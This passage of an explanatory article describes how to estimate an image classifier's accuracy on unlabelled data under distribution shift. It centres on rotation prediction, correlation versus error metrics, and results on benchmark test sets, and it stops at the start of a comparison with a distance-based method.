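# Estimating a classifier's accuracy without labels from rotation prediction and other self-supervised tasks

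## What does it mean to estimate accuracy without labels?

An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as tumour or healthy tissue. Its classification accuracy is the share of pictures it assigns correctly. People normally measure this by comparing its answers with the correct classes in a test set, which is a collection of pictures they have already labelled. Label-free accuracy estimation tries to estimate accuracy from pictures that nobody has labelled. This is useful because people often use classifiers on pictures unlike the ones they were trained on, where the old test score may be badly wrong and new labels are expensive.

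In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained networks to detect tumour in small patches of lymph-node slides from some hospitals, then tested them on slides from another. Average accuracy was 93.2% on fresh patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% at the new hospital. Earlier work on similar slides suggests that the main difference between hospitals is staining, the dyeing of tissue before it goes under the microscope. Some of the 23-point drop may reflect harder slides at the new hospital rather than the change of hospital, but the lower accuracy matters to a pathologist there whatever its cause. Accuracy at the new hospital also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points, so even someone who knew the average drop could not infer the accuracy of their own trained network from it.

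Koh and colleagues had labels for the new hospital, but a hospital that buys such a classifier usually doesn't, and neither do many other users, such as radar operators. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) estimates a detector's error rate as conditions change. It compares two methods, and most estimates from the better one are within ten percentage points of the true rate.

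Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, gave the problem a name, automatic model evaluation, and a formal statement. There is a training set of pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, each an image and its class, and a classifier $f$ that has learned from them. There is also an unlabelled test set of $M$ images with the same possible classes. The true accuracy on it is

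$$a = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}[f(x_j) = y_j],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The labels $y_j$ are missing, so an estimator has to produce a number $\hat a$ close to $a$ from $f$ and the images alone. It follows that two test sets with identical pictures but different correct labels get the same estimate. Every estimator therefore leans on some assumption about how images and labels hang together.

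The classifiers in this literature are mostly neural networks with two parts. The backbone, which is nearly all of the network, turns an image into a list of numbers called features. The head is a small output layer that turns the features into one score per class, and several heads for different tasks can share one backbone. The softmax function rescales the class scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into positive numbers that add up to 1, $s_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_l e^{z_l}$, and the largest of these is the network's confidence. A confidence of 0.9 means a 90% chance of being right only if the classifier is calibrated, which *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) defines as agreement between the highest output and the true probability of the most likely class. Softmax does not guarantee calibration, and a classifier that is calibrated at one hospital may not be at the next, which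 is a persistent concern about estimators based on confidence.

### Three ways the data can change

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it now receives. It comes in three forms, which can violate different assumptions.

The distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, can change while the distribution of labels for a given input, $p(y \mid x)$, stays the same. For example, a patch containing a tumour still contains one if the laboratory uses a stronger dye. Most label-free estimators assume this kind of change, as *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out. One of them, importance weighting, computes accuracy on old labelled examples, giving more weight to those whose features are more common in the new data. It works poorly if no old slide resembles the new ones.

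The class mix can change too. Under label shift, the class frequencies $p(y)$ change while the distribution of images within each class, $p(x \mid y)$, stays the same. Suppose a wildlife classifier gets 95% of deer right and 60% of foxes. Its accuracy is 91.5% at a site with nine deer to every fox and 77.5% at a site with equal numbers, even though its accuracy on each animal is unchanged. Label shift rarely occurs alone in real camera traps. Koh and colleagues report that illumination, camera angle, background and vegetation vary from trap to trap, along with the animal frequencies.

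Finally, the meaning of the labels can change, which changes $p(y \mid x)$. For example, a new clinical guideline might stop counting very small clusters of tumour cells as tumour. Some of the network's answers would then be wrong, even though neither the slides nor the answers had changed. No estimator that uses only the images can detect this.

### The test collections that recur

To check an estimator, researchers need labeled test sets, but they withhold the labels until the estimate is made. Many of these test sets are based on one of two standard collections. CIFAR-10 contains tiny photographs in ten classes, such as cat, ship and truck, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in a thousand classes.

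- CIFAR-10-C consists of CIFAR-10 test images that a program has spoiled. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, defined 15 kinds of corruption, among them noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, at five strengths each, which makes 75 versions.
- CIFAR-10.1 holds about 2,000 new photographs that Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, picked from the same source as CIFAR-10 by the same rules. Common networks still fell from about 93% to about 85%.
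- ImageNet-V2 repeats the exercise with 10,000 new ImageNet-style photographs. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, found drops of 11 to 14 points; a later estimate by Engstrom and others puts the drop below 3.6.
- ImageNet-Sketch, introduced in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019), has 50,000 black-and-white sketches, 50 for each ImageNet class.
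- ImageNet-A has 7,500 unaltered photographs in 200 classes. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, kept them because a widely used network, ResNet-50, got them wrong; a different network scored about 2%.

CIFAR-10-C is a synthetic shift, made by altering images with a program. The other four are natural shifts, which come from how people gathered the images. Koh and colleagues warn that a model can withstand image corruptions and still fail when the dataset changes. Likewise, an estimator's success on the 75 corruptions is only weak evidence that it will work on images from new hospitals.

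### A task that comes with its own answers

In a self-supervised task, a mechanical rule generates the correct answers from the data. In rotation prediction, for example, we rotate a photograph by a known angle, such as 90 degrees, and a network predicts the angle. We can therefore compute the network's score on any collection of images, including unlabeled ones from a new camera. This score may or may not be informative about classification accuracy.

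Rotation prediction began as a way to learn features. In *Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations*, Gidaris, Singh and Komodakis (2018) used it to train a backbone without labels. They gave the network four copies of each image, rotated by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and trained it to predict the rotation. The loss is the average over the four copies of $-\log$ of the probability that the network assigns to the correct angle. Flipping and transposing the pixel grid produces these rotations exactly, so they leave no artifacts that the network could use to identify the angle. Most photographs have a definite correct answer because people hold cameras upright and photograph things the right way up. Gidaris and colleagues name pictures of round objects as an exception. A lymph-node patch has no obvious top either, so rotation prediction may be poorly suited to the hospital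 case above.

They argued that a network can hardly tell which way up a dog is without having learned something about heads, tails and legs. To test this, they froze the first two blocks of a rotation-trained network and trained a new classifier on those blocks' output with CIFAR-10 labels. It reached 91.16% accuracy, against 92.80% for the same architecture trained on labels throughout and 72.50% when the frozen blocks had random weights. The features therefore carry a good deal of information about object class, but the amount depends on the layer. With a smaller classifier on top, features from the second of four blocks gave 89.06% and features from the fourth only 61.73%, presumably because the last layers specialise in predicting rotation.

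Gidaris and colleagues also measured accuracy on both tasks after every 20 passes through the training data, and found that rotation accuracy and object accuracy rose together. They compared successive stages of one network on one kind of test image, so their result doesn't show whether a finished network's two accuracies fall together as the test images change. Deng, Gould and Zheng (2021) studied that question in *What Does Rotation Prediction Tell Us about Classifier Accuracy*.

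### Correlation and error

Suppose an experimenter has $N$ labelled test sets. For test set $i$, let $p_i$ be the proxy, a quantity that needs no labels, such as rotation accuracy; let $a_i$ be the true classification accuracy and $\hat a_i$ the estimate. Bars mark averages. Pearson's correlation,

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (p_i - \bar p)(a_i - \bar a)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (p_i - \bar p)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}},$$

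is 1 or −1 when all the points lie on a sloping straight line and near 0 when there is no linear trend. Spearman's rank correlation applies the same formula to the ranks (best test set, second best and so on), so it rewards getting the order right even if the relation is curved. R squared is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \hat a_i)^2}{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2},$$

the share of the variation in accuracy that the estimates account for. For an ordinary least-squares line, judged on the points used to fit it, R squared is simply $r^2$. On fresh test sets it can be much lower, even negative.

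The remaining two measures are in percentage points. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average of $|\hat a_i - a_i|$. Root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, so large errors count for more. For example, errors of 1, 1 and 10 points have an MAE of 4 and an RMSE of 5.8.

An estimator can correlate strongly with true accuracy and still have large errors. One that is always 20 points too high correlates perfectly. An estimator can also have small errors without any correlation. If every test set has an accuracy between 84% and 86%, a constant guess of 85% is never off by more than a point. Correlation shows that a proxy carries usable information, but only the errors show whether a conversion from proxy to accuracy that was fitted on some test sets still holds on others. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026), which predicts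 how chest X-ray classifiers will perform on other scanners and patient groups, reports both mean absolute errors and a Pearson correlation of 0.95 between predicted and real changes in performance.

The "true" accuracy is also measured from a sample, so it is uncertain too. Recht and colleagues calculated that a classifier scoring 90% on 2,000 images has a 95% confidence interval of 88.6% to 91.3%. CIFAR-10.1 is about that size, so researchers cannot use it to distinguish an estimation error of half a point from no error.

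### Distance as the first proxy

Deng and Zheng's method, published at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2021, is the immediate precursor of the rotation estimator. Deng and Zheng started from one labelled set that resembles the training data. For photographs, they cut out the objects, put a random patch of another photograph behind them, and applied three of six alterations (contrast, rotation, colour, brightness, sharpness, position) at random strengths. These changes don't affect what the object is, so the altered set keeps its labels. They made 1,600 synthetic test sets of photographs and 3,000 of handwritten digits this way, then measured the classifier's accuracy on each.

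Next they needed a number to say how far each set lies from the training data. They took the features from the network's second-to-last layer and computed their mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the latter recording how the features spread and vary together. The Fréchet distance to the training set's $\mu_0$ and $\Sigma_0$ is

$$\mathrm{FD} = \lVert \mu_0 - \mu \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_0 + \Sigma - 2(\Sigma_0 \Sigma)^{1/2}\right).$$

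The first term grows as the average feature moves, and the second grows as the spread changes. Accuracy fell as distance grew, with a Spearman correlation of about −0.91 for both digits and photographs. Deng and Zheng then fitted a straight line, $\hat a = w_1 \mathrm{FD} + w_0$, to the synthetic sets. To estimate accuracy on a new unlabelled set, they compute its distance and read the accuracy off the line. They also trained a small neural network to predict accuracy from the distance, the mean and a summary of the covariance.

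Five real test sets served as the trial, two of digits and three of photographs in 12 classes. All figures are percentages.

| Test set | True accuracy | Estimate from the line | Estimate from the neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (digits) | 25.46 | 26.28 | 27.52 |
| USPS (digits) | 64.08 | 50.14 | 64.11 |
| Pascal (photographs) | 86.13 | 83.87 | 87.76 |
| Caltech (photographs) | 93.40 | 79.77 | 89.39 |
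| ImageNet (photographs) | 88.83 | 83.19 | 91.82 |

Despite the correlation of −0.91, the line's RMSE was 9.87 points on digits and 8.62 on photographs. The neural network's RMSE was much lower, at 1.46 and 3.04, but it needed far more synthetic sets for training than the 50 used to fit the line. These results come from only five test sets. On photographs, counting the images with confidence above 0.7 gave an RMSE of 1.49, lower than either regression. The same rule had an RMSE of 18.11 on digits, and nobody could have known which cutoff to choose without labels.

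Predicting accuracy from distance failed on Caltech. Its pictures are easy to classify because they show one prominent object on a plain background, but plain backgrounds are also very unlike the cluttered scenes in the training data. The distance was therefore large, and the straight line predicted low accuracy. The distance measures how unusual the images are, but not whether the difference makes them easier to classify. A score on a second task can at least rise when the pictures get easier. In their 2021 paper, Deng and colleagues kept the synthetic test sets and the straight line but replaced the distance with rotation accuracy.

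## How does rotation prediction turn unlabelled images into an accuracy estimate?

Deng and colleagues train one network both to classify an image and to predict how far it has been rotated. They then measure both accuracies on hundreds of altered versions of a labelled test set and fit a straight line relating the two. To estimate accuracy on new, unlabelled images, they rotate each image four ways, measure how often the network predicts the correct angle, and use the line to convert that rotation accuracy into a classification accuracy.

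### One backbone, two heads

The network is an ordinary image classifier, such as ResNet-50, with one extra layer called the rotation head. The classifier's usual final layer, the class head, gives $K$ scores, one per class. The rotation head uses the same features to give four scores, one each for 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. In both heads, every score is a weighted sum of all the features, so a rotation head on 2,000 features adds only about 8,000 weights to the millions in ResNet-50.

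Deng and colleagues wanted a second task that would need little change to the network and would not make classification harder to learn or less accurate. Rotation prediction met these conditions in their experiments, whereas solving jigsaw puzzles made of image pieces lowered classification accuracy by about two points.

Both tasks use the cross-entropy loss, which is $-\log$ of the probability that the network assigns to the correct answer. Write $R_r(x)$ for image $x$ turned by angle $r$, and $y$ for its class. The losses are

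$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} = -\log p_{\text{cls}}(y \mid x), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{rot}} = -\frac{1}{4}\sum_{r \in \{0^\circ, 90^\circ, 180^\circ, 270^\circ\}} \log p_{\text{rot}}(r \mid R_r(x)),$$

and training minimises their plain sum, $\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{rot}}$. The rotation loss is the one that Gidaris and colleagues used. Under joint training, each update changes the backbone to reduce both losses, so the features have to serve both tasks.

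An unweighted sum of the two losses gives the tasks unequal influence. A network that spreads its probability evenly has a rotation loss of $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. Its class loss is $\log 10 \approx 2.30$ with ten classes and $\log 200 \approx 5.30$ with 200, so the more classes there are, the smaller rotation's initial share of the total. *Understanding Calibration of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Classification* (2023) uses the same pair of heads but multiplies the rotation loss by an adjustable weight. It also computes the class loss on the rotated copies, which trains the classifier to recognise rotated objects, whereas Deng and colleagues compute it only on the upright image.

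Joint training needs roughly four times the computation of ordinary training because the backbone processes four copies of each image. Both heads use the upright copy.

### Fitting the line on altered images

Suppose a test set has $M$ images, and $\hat r$ is the angle to which the rotation head gives the highest score. Rotation accuracy is

$$a^{\text{rot}} = \frac{1}{4M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{r} \mathbb{1}[\hat r(R_r(x_j)) = r].$$

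Yu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with the Projection Norm*, use rotation error, which is one minus rotation accuracy. Neither score depends on the class head, so replacing that head with a much worse one would leave rotation accuracy unchanged on every test set, and only a newly fitted line would reflect the change.

To fit the line, Deng and colleagues need many test sets on which they know both accuracies. The sets must differ from one another, share the training set's classes and contain enough images. Few real collections qualify, so they alter one labelled set many times and reuse its labels, as Deng and Zheng did for their distance method. The labelled set should come from the same source as the training data but share no images with it. A network usually does better on images it has trained on, so including them would give a misleading relation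 between the two accuracies.

| Training images | Network | Labelled images to alter | Synthetic test sets | Real test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST training set (digits) | LeNet-5 | MNIST test set | 1,000 | SVHN, USPS |
| CIFAR-10 training set | DenseNet-40-12 | CIFAR-10 test set | 500 | CIFAR-10.1 |
| COCO training set (photographs, 12 classes) | ResNet-50 | COCO validation set | 500 | Caltech, Pascal, ImageNet |

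For the digits, they replace the plain background with pieces of COCO photographs. For CIFAR-10, 75 of the 500 sets are the corrupted versions in CIFAR-10-C. To make each of the other 425, they randomly pick three of seven alterations (sharpness, histogram equalisation, colour temperature, solarising, automatic contrast, brightness and rotation) and apply them at random strengths. Seven alterations allow only 35 combinations of three, so each occurs about twelve times on average and much of the variety comes from the strengths. They make the COCO sets the same way.

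Rotation is an odd alteration to include because it directly interferes with rotation prediction. A photograph tilted by 45 degrees is halfway between two of the four possible answers, so strong tilts could lower rotation accuracy more than classification accuracy and move some sets away from the general trend.

Each synthetic set $i$ gives a pair of accuracies, $(a_i^{\text{rot}}, a_i^{\text{cls}})$, and the line is

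$$a^{\text{cls}} = w_1 a^{\text{rot}} + w_0.$$

Ordinary least squares would choose $w_1$ and $w_0$ to minimise the squared vertical gaps between the points and the line, so a few stray sets could pull the line a long way. Deng and colleagues use the Huber loss instead. For a gap $e$ and a threshold $\delta$, it is

$$\ell(e) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}e^2 & \text{if } |e| \le \delta, \\ \delta\left(|e| - \tfrac{1}{2}\delta\right) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

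With a threshold of 2 points, for example, a set 10 points off the line contributes 18 to the total rather than 50. This limits how much a few outlying sets can shift the fitted line, but it doesn't help if the synthetic sets as a group follow a different line from real images.

Deng and colleagues also varied the number of synthetic sets. The RMSE on real test sets was fairly stable once they used more than 200, which makes sense for a line with only two parameters. They suspect that the sets also need to be diverse. That seems right to me, because if the classifier's accuracy were near 90% on every synthetic set, the slope would be poorly determined and an estimate near 60% would be a long extrapolation.

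Each trained classifier needs its own fitted line. On the unaltered CIFAR-10 test set, VGG-19 predicts 92.07% of rotations correctly and ResNet-26 only 87.84%, yet their classification accuracies are nearly equal, at 92.51% and 92.84%. A line fitted for one would give wrong estimates for the other.

### From a rotation score to an estimate

Suppose the line for a ten-class network has $w_1 = 1.28$ and $w_0 = -0.22$. These values are illustrative, not fitted to synthetic sets. They describe a line that passes through guessing on both tasks (25% and 10%) and very close to DenseNet-40-12's scores on the unaltered CIFAR-10 test set (91.28% for rotation and 94.75% for classification). If the network names 80% of the rotations correctly on a new set of images, the estimate is

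$$\hat a = 1.28 \times 0.80 - 0.22 = 0.804,$$

or 80.4%. Nothing keeps a straight line within the possible range. With these values, any rotation accuracy above about 95.3% gives an estimate above 100%, which a user would have to cut back to 100%.

The new images are also only a sample of what the camera will see, so rotation accuracy has a sampling error, and the slope multiplies it. If all four angles are equally hard and $\rho$ is the correlation between getting one copy of an image right and getting another copy of it right, the standard error of the estimate is

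$$\mathrm{SE} = |w_1|\sqrt{\frac{a^{\text{rot}}(1-a^{\text{rot}})}{4M}\,(1 + 3\rho)}.$$

With 1,000 images and a rotation accuracy of 80%, this is about 0.8 points if errors on the four copies of an image are independent ($\rho = 0$). It is about 1.6 points if the four answers for an image are always all right or all wrong ($\rho = 1$), since the 4,000 answers then carry no more information than 1,000. Some clustering is likely, because some images, such as a picture of a ball, give few clues at any angle. A user can measure the clustering by computing the share of correct answers for each image and checking how much it varies between images.

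With 10,000 images, the range shrinks to between 0.3 and 0.5 points. But a new environment can lie off the line, and collecting more images doesn't reduce that error.

### Does the extra head harm the classifier?

Rotation prediction would be of little use for estimating accuracy if training on it made the classifier worse. Deng and colleagues trained three networks on CIFAR-10 with and without the rotation task and compared their classification accuracy, in percent, on the ordinary test set.

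| Network | Without rotation | With rotation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-26 | 92.86 ± 0.10 | 92.84 ± 0.10 |
| DenseNet-40-12 | 94.65 ± 0.15 | 94.75 ± 0.15 |
| VGG-19 | 92.31 ± 0.13 | 92.51 ± 0.20 |

The largest difference is 0.2 points, about the size of the reported spread, so the rotation task did no visible harm in this comparison. But it covers only small, clean images, and people want label-free estimates for larger, less clean ones.

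Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues had already tested the same kind of extra head on corrupted images in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), giving the rotation loss a weight of 0.5. The head raised accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 94.7% to 95.5%, and average accuracy across the corruptions from 72.3% to 76.9%. Accuracy rose by 11.6 points on Gaussian noise but fell slightly on JPEG compression. The head was also tested against adversarial attacks, which change pixels slightly to cause mistakes. In networks trained to resist such attacks, it raised accuracy under attack from 44.8% to 50.4% but lowered clean accuracy from 84.2% to 83.5%.

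The training schedule matters too. In another experiment, Hendrycks and colleagues trained on rotation alone for 100 passes through the data and then on rotation and classification together for 40, using training sets with some wrong class labels. Averaged over all levels of label noise, the error on CIFAR-10 fell from 27.4% to 21.8%. But when all the labels were correct, the error was higher than with normal training, by 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.3 points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. They attribute this to the number of passes they chose, and found that longer training could close the gap.

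Improved robustness makes the method harder to use on an existing classifier. A jointly trained network may be several points more accurate on blurred or noisy images than the same architecture trained on classes alone, even if the two are equally accurate on clean images. Its estimated accuracy therefore can't be used as an estimate of the original's. Retraining can change accuracy under shift even without a new task, as it did for Koh and colleagues' tumour detectors. A hospital that wants to use joint training has to deploy the retrained network instead of using it only to estimate the original's accuracy.

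### Keeping the existing classifier

A faster variant adds only a rotation head to the trained classifier. The backbone and class head stay frozen, and training minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rot}}$ over the new head's weights alone. The classifier's predictions don't change, so the estimate applies to the network already in use. Training is quick because the four rotated copies of each image go through the backbone only once, and the stored features are then used to fit a single small layer. This step needs no class labels, but it does need access to the features, which a supplier may not provide.

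The drawback is that the frozen features were not trained to preserve orientation. A dog's orientation is of little use to a classifier that has already recognised the dog, so the classifier's last layers may discard that information, much as the last block of Gidaris and colleagues' rotation-trained network lost information about objects. Attaching the rotation head to an earlier layer might help. Deng and colleagues believed that, under joint training, the correlation would persist after such a change as long as the two tasks still shared features, but they had not tested this.

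A weak rotation head also makes the estimate noisier. Suppose rotation accuracy on frozen features ranges only from 45% to 60% while classification accuracy ranges from 35% to 95%, which gives a slope of 4. At a rotation accuracy of 50%, an estimate of classification accuracy from 1,000 images then has a standard error between 3.2 and 6.3 points, even if every environment lies exactly on the line.

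Accuracy can also be estimated without a rotation head. Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, compare the classifier's predictions on an upright image and a rotated copy. If the predicted classes differ, the score is 0. If they agree, the score is the geometric mean of the two confidences, so confidences of 0.9 and 0.4 give 0.6. They average this score over the three rotations and all the images, and call the result effective invariance. It is higher when the classifier gives the same answer at every angle, whereas a rotation head has to detect the angle. Estimating accuracy from effective invariance still requires a fitted relation between the two.

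| | Joint training | Frozen features | Effective invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data for training | The full training set, with class labels | Images from the original source, without class labels | None |
| What needs training | The whole network | The rotation head | Nothing |
| Separate labelled images from the original source | Yes, to fit the line | Yes, to fit the line | Yes, to fit the line |
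| Labels from the new environment | None | None | None |
| Classifier that the estimate describes | The retrained one | The existing one | The existing one |

Fitting the line takes a fair amount of computation. For CIFAR-10, 500 synthetic sets of 10,000 images, each turned four ways, require 20 million passes through the network. That is as many forward passes as 100 rounds of joint training on the 50,000 training images, but without the weight updates. Using 200 sets would reduce the total to 8 million. The line only has to be fitted once per classifier, and each new environment then needs four passes per image.

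The amount of computation matters more when comparing many classifiers. In *What Does Softmax Probability Tell Us about Classifiers Ranking*, Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024) worked with 573 models and avoided most accuracy estimators because each model would have needed its own predictor trained on many datasets. They used scores computed from the class probabilities, which need no change to the network. Some of these scores still require labelled images from the original source. For example, difference of confidence, described in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025), starts from the accuracy on such images and corrects it by the change in average confidence, without needing synthetic sets.

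Peng, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *CAME*, raise the different practical objection that earlier estimators need the training set at evaluation time, which is awkward on a small device or in a car. This applies much less to rotation prediction, because once the line is fitted, the user needs only the network and two numbers, $w_1$ and $w_0$. A supplier could train both heads, fit the line on its own labelled images and deliver the numbers with the classifier, so the hospital would not need the training data.

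## How closely did the two accuracies track each other in the original experiments?

On altered copies of the same images, rotation accuracy and classification accuracy were closely correlated, with coefficients between 0.88 and 0.99. But estimates from the fitted lines were less reliable on real test sets. They came within 4 points of the true accuracy on five of the six that Deng and colleagues tried, and missed by more than 12 points on the other. The high correlations are partly due to the wide range of damage in the altered images, so they are weaker evidence about real environments than they seem.

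### Correlations across the synthetic test sets

Deng and colleagues computed Pearson's correlation $r$ between the two accuracies across the synthetic test sets of each image collection. They used the three collections from the fitted lines, plus CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes and 500 training images per class.

| Collection | Classes | Network | $r$ |
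|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | LeNet-5 | above 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | DenseNet-40-12 | 0.977 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | ResNet-26 | 0.918 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | ResNet-44 | 0.910 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | DenseNet-40-12 | 0.950 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | VGG-19 | 0.921 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | ResNet-50 | 0.919 |
| COCO | 12 | ResNet-50 | 0.883 |

Each value describes one trained network across many test sets, 1,000 for MNIST and 500 for each of the others. Estimation requires this relation because the user has one classifier and a changing environment. Deng and colleagues point out on their project page that choosing between classifiers on a fixed test set is a different problem.

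They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with five networks and got correlations from 0.975 to 0.990, with a mean of 0.983 and a standard deviation of 0.005. The relation on CIFAR-10 therefore doesn't depend on one particular architecture. The correlation for DenseNet-40-12 was 0.981 here and 0.977 in the main experiment, presumably because they trained it twice, so differences of a few thousandths between networks mean little.

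The correlation between the two accuracies seems to weaken with more classes. CIFAR-100 has the same kind of tiny photograph as CIFAR-10, and Deng and colleagues altered both sets of images by the same recipe, so comparing them is a fairly clean test of the effect of more classes. All three networks they tried on both had a lower correlation on CIFAR-100. The share of variation in accuracy that a straight line leaves unexplained, $1 - r^2$, was 4% to 5% on CIFAR-10 and 10% to 17% on CIFAR-100. Deng and colleagues speculate, but did not test, that the correlation would fall further with 10,000 classes but stay high. COCO has only 12 classes and the lowest correlation of all, so something besides the number of classes must also matter.

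The 500 points behind each correlation are less independent than they look, because all 500 sets contain the same photographs and 425 of them come from a few dozen combinations of alterations. Photographs from two real environments differ in content as well as clarity, but differences in content can't weaken the correlation among the synthetic sets because those sets all have the same content.

### How much error a high correlation leaves

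A correlation of 0.883 sounds close to one of 0.977, but the errors they imply are far apart. For a least-squares line, $1 - r^2$ is the variance of the points around the line divided by the total variance of accuracy. If $\sigma_a$ is the standard deviation of classification accuracy across test sets, the typical distance of a test set from the line is therefore

$$\sigma_{\text{res}} = \sigma_a \sqrt{1 - r^2}.$$

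Suppose, for illustration, that $\sigma_a$ is 15 points, which is roughly what we would get if accuracies were spread evenly from 43% to 95%. This value does not come from the experiments.

| $r$ | Share of variance unexplained | Typical distance from the line (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.990 | 2.0% | 2.1 |
| 0.977 | 4.5% | 3.2 |
| 0.950 | 9.8% | 4.7 |
| 0.920 | 15.4% | 5.9 |
| 0.883 | 22.0% | 7.0 |

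With this spread, the COCO line would have more than twice the error of the CIFAR-10 line. If the distances also follow a bell curve, about one test set in twenty lies more than twice the typical distance from its line, which is 6.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 14 points on COCO. Reducing the typical error to 2 points would require a correlation of about 0.991.

These are errors on test sets like the ones used for the fit. On those sets, the robust line that Deng and colleagues fitted can't have a smaller squared error than the least-squares line. A real environment may also lie further from the line than any of those sets.

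### Why a wide range of damage raises the correlation

The same formula also works in the other direction. Keep the scatter around the line fixed and let the test sets vary more in difficulty, and $r$ goes up although no single estimate gets any better. Let $\sigma_{\text{line}}$ be the standard deviation of the line's predictions across test sets. For an upward-sloping least-squares line,

$$r = \frac{\sigma_{\text{line}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{line}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{res}}^2}}.$$

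With a scatter of 3.2 points, $r$ is 0.977 if the predictions have a standard deviation of 14.7 points, 0.84 if it is 5 points, and 0.53 if it is 2 points. The network and its typical error are the same in all three cases.

The images of Hendrycks and Dietterich include each corruption at five strengths, which tends to produce a wide spread of accuracies. Mild noise leaves most of the features intact, so both accuracies stay high, while severe noise destroys edges and textures that both heads rely on, so both accuracies fall. Much of the correlation could therefore arise because badly damaged images are hard for any task. If only the mildest corruptions were kept, the correlation would probably be lower even if the line were just as accurate there.

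Narrowing the range of the data changes a correlation even when the underlying relation stays the same. *Correlation in restricted ranges of data* (Bland and Altman, 2011) discusses a medical example, a study of 150 diabetic adults in which waist measurement and body mass index had an overall correlation of 0.85. The study also reported different correlations for patients in different bands of body mass index, as if the relation itself changed from band to band.

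Users of an accuracy estimator usually need to know something like whether accuracy at a new site is 93% or 87%. They rarely need help noticing that a classifier fails on very noisy images. A correlation computed over a range of 50 percentage points gives little indication of whether the estimator can detect a difference of six points.

### Estimates on six real test sets

Deng and colleagues then used the lines on real test sets that they had not used to fit them. Figures are percentages, and errors are in percentage points.

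| Test set | Training images | Estimate | True accuracy | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (digits) | MNIST | 24.84 | 23.06 | +1.78 |
| USPS (digits) | MNIST | 53.10 | 65.52 | −12.42 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10 | 91.89 | 88.15 | +3.74 |
| Caltech (photographs) | COCO | 90.70 | 92.61 | −1.91 |
| Pascal (photographs) | COCO | 89.29 | 86.43 | +2.86 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | COCO | 90.98 | 87.83 | +3.15 |

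The RMSE was 8.87 points on digits, 3.74 on CIFAR-10.1 and 2.68 on photographs. Four of the six estimates were too high, and overestimates are more worrying than underestimates when someone is deciding whether a classifier is safe to use.

The error of 3.74 points on CIFAR-10.1 is large compared with the drop in accuracy that the method was supposed to detect. The same kind of network averages 94.75% on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, so its accuracy fell by about 6.6 points. The line predicted a fall of about 2.9 points, less than half of that. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference, since the standard error of a true accuracy of 88% on 2,000 images is only about 0.7 points. Still, the estimate of 91.89% was better than assuming that accuracy had stayed at 94.75%.

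The results on the three photograph sets are more troubling. The true accuracies range over 6.2 points, from 86.43% to 92.61%, while the estimates range over only 1.7. The estimated accuracy is also 0.28 points higher on ImageNet than on Caltech, although the classifier was 4.8 points more accurate on Caltech. Missing that gap matters more than getting the order wrong, because a small change in either estimate could reverse the order.

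The 4.8-point gap is probably too large to be an accident of small samples, unless the Caltech set is much smaller than the ImageNet set. Every percentage that Deng and colleagues obtained by counting ImageNet pictures is a whole multiple of 1/600, so the ImageNet set probably holds 600 images. The standard error of its true accuracy would then be about 1.3 points.

The rotation estimates for the three photograph sets had an RMSE of 2.68 points. Guessing 88.96%, the average of the true accuracies, for every set would have given 2.65. Choosing that constant requires labels, so it isn't a rival method, but the comparison shows how little the estimates captured of the differences between the sets. The estimates' R squared on these sets is about −0.04. Three test sets are too few to settle anything, but the result is consistent with the worry about narrow ranges.

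With all six test sets pooled, the correlation between estimated and true accuracy is 0.98, because SVHN and USPS are far harder than the other four and the estimates reflect that. This high correlation hides the lines' failure to separate an accuracy of 87% from one of 93%, though they could be used to distinguish a working classifier from a failing one.

The photograph errors are still smaller than one might expect from a correlation of 0.883. One possible reason is that the synthetic sets lie closer to the line where accuracy is high than among heavily damaged images, since all three photograph sets contain clear images on which the classifier does well. The spread of accuracy across the COCO sets may also be less than the 15 points assumed above.

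### Comparison with the distance method

Deng and Zheng had tested their distance method on the same two collections of digits and three collections of photographs. They trained their own networks, so the true accuracies differ by up to 2.4 points between the two studies, but that is close enough for a useful comparison.

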